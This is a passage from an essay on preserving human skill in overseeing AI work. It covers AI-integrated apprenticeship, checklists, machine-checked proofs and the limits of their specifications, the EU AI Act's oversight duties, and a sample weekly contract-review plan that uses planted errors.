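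Rousse and Scapini want to rebuild apprenticeship to include AI. In their "AI-calibrated apprenticeship", a beginner does enough of the basic work to understand it, but need not do every task by hand. A novice accountant, for example, would reconcile some accounts personally and then compare the AI's results with known examples. A mentor would explain why an output is adequate or not, and the novice would practise diagnosing the AI's failures instead of just accepting corrections. Employers would have to protect junior posts, give novices limited assignments with real consequences, and keep a shared library of AI failures.

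Rousse and Scapini's main example is Maya, an accountant with 15 years' experience at a restaurant chain, who used ChatGPT to build a revenue-reporting system in software she had never used. She caught mistakes by comparing its results with her own spreadsheets. For example, the AI sometimes gave her figures for a whole financial year when she had asked for particular days. Maya could catch them because she already knew the accounts, so her success does not show that a beginner could learn accounting this way. Rousse and Scapini call their proposal exploratory and report no trial of it.

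The proposal relies on seniors explaining their judgements. When an experienced reviewer rejects a draft without explanation, the trainee doesn't learn what cue prompted the rejection. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring experts to write down their reasons or to imagine how the decision could turn out badly. Such explanations will leave out some tacit knowledge, but asking experts about a specific recent case may draw out more, as it did with neonatal nurses. Explaining takes seniors' time, and it works only if the organisation still has seniors with practical experience.

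### Checklists and machine-checked proofs

Some checks depend much less on intuition. With a checklist of required items, a reviewer can spot an omission by its unticked box. Software can do some of these checks, such as confirming that a contract has a termination clause. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for properties that need no judgement, so that people can concentrate on the rest.

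A checklist can show that a contract limits the supplier's liability, but not that the limit suits this deal. People can also tick boxes without reading, and a checklist that lacks an important item can look complete, as the pruned fault trees did. Reviewers can partly guard against this by writing their own list before they open the official one.

Machine-checked proofs give much stronger assurance. A proof checker is a program that accepts an argument only if every step follows from stated assumptions by fixed rules, so a reviewer does not have to search the steps for gaps, even if an AI wrote them all. Tomašev and colleagues point out that mathematical proofs and formally verified code require little trust in whoever produced them.

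Somebody must still decide whether the proof establishes the right thing. Suppose a program is meant to sort a list of names, and a proof shows that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name would also meet this specification, because an empty list is in order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input. A person who has written sorting programs might notice this omission at once, but the proof checker cannot detect it, because it only checks the program against the specification it is given.

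With proof checking, the reviewer therefore checks the specification instead of the solution. This is usually worthwhile when the specification is a page long and the program is thousands of lines. Proof checking helps little with open-ended research or a business plan, where nobody can state exactly what a correct result would be.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 mainly concerns design. The company providing the system must build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system.

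Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An employer could not meet this duty by having an untrained clerk approve whatever an AI recruitment system recommends.

These duties were due to apply, under the Act as adopted in 2024, from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Organisations should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to their system.

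Neither article of the Act requires continuing practice. An organisation could appoint a well-qualified reviewer, give her no unaided practice for five years and still point to her qualifications. The World Economic Forum article proposes requiring overseers to demonstrate that they can override a system, and employers to provide structured practice without it. Unaided cases and planted errors could provide evidence of both, though the Act doesn't require either method.

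### An illustration: one week of contract review

This plan is an untested illustration. Each week, two senior lawyers and a trainee work a total of 120 hours and review 30 supplier contracts, all drafted by AI.

| When | What the team does | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Every contract | Before opening the draft, the reviewer reads a summary of the deal and spends five minutes listing the clauses and risks to expect. The team's checklist comes afterwards. | 2.5 |
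| Monday | One senior plants an error in a draft for each of the other two, keeps clean copies and reveals the errors by evening. The seniors take turns. | 1.5 |
| Wednesday | The trainee and one senior each write a contract without AI, then compare it with the AI's version. | 5 |
| Thursday | The trainee reviews a slightly harder contract than last week's, and a senior then explains aloud what to look for in it. | 2 |
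| Friday | The team discusses errors it missed and problems that have come up in contracts already signed. | 1.5 |
| Once a quarter | In a half-day rehearsal, the AI's drafts begin to omit a clause without warning. | 1, on average |

The plan takes about 13.5 hours a week, or 11% of the team's time. If that is too much, the team could make the lists only for unusual or high-value contracts. The team should keep some unaided drafting, especially for the trainee, who has no earlier experience to rely on.

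A team can use the lists made before reading to find out why a reviewer missed an omission. Suppose the AI leaves out a clause that would let the client end the contract if the supplier is sold. If the trainee did not list the clause, he probably did not know it belonged there, and a senior colleague should teach him. If he listed it but still approved the draft, he knew enough to catch the error, so the team should look at how he works, for example whether he compares the draft with his list or had too many contracts to read that day.

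Two planted errors a week make 26 in a quarter. If the team catches half of them, its true detection rate for errors of that kind could be from about 30% to 70%. That range is too wide to rank the three lawyers or detect a small decline, but the team would know that it can't rely on review alone to catch such errors. It could then add a second reader for the most valuable contracts while it works out whether the reviewers need more knowledge or more time.
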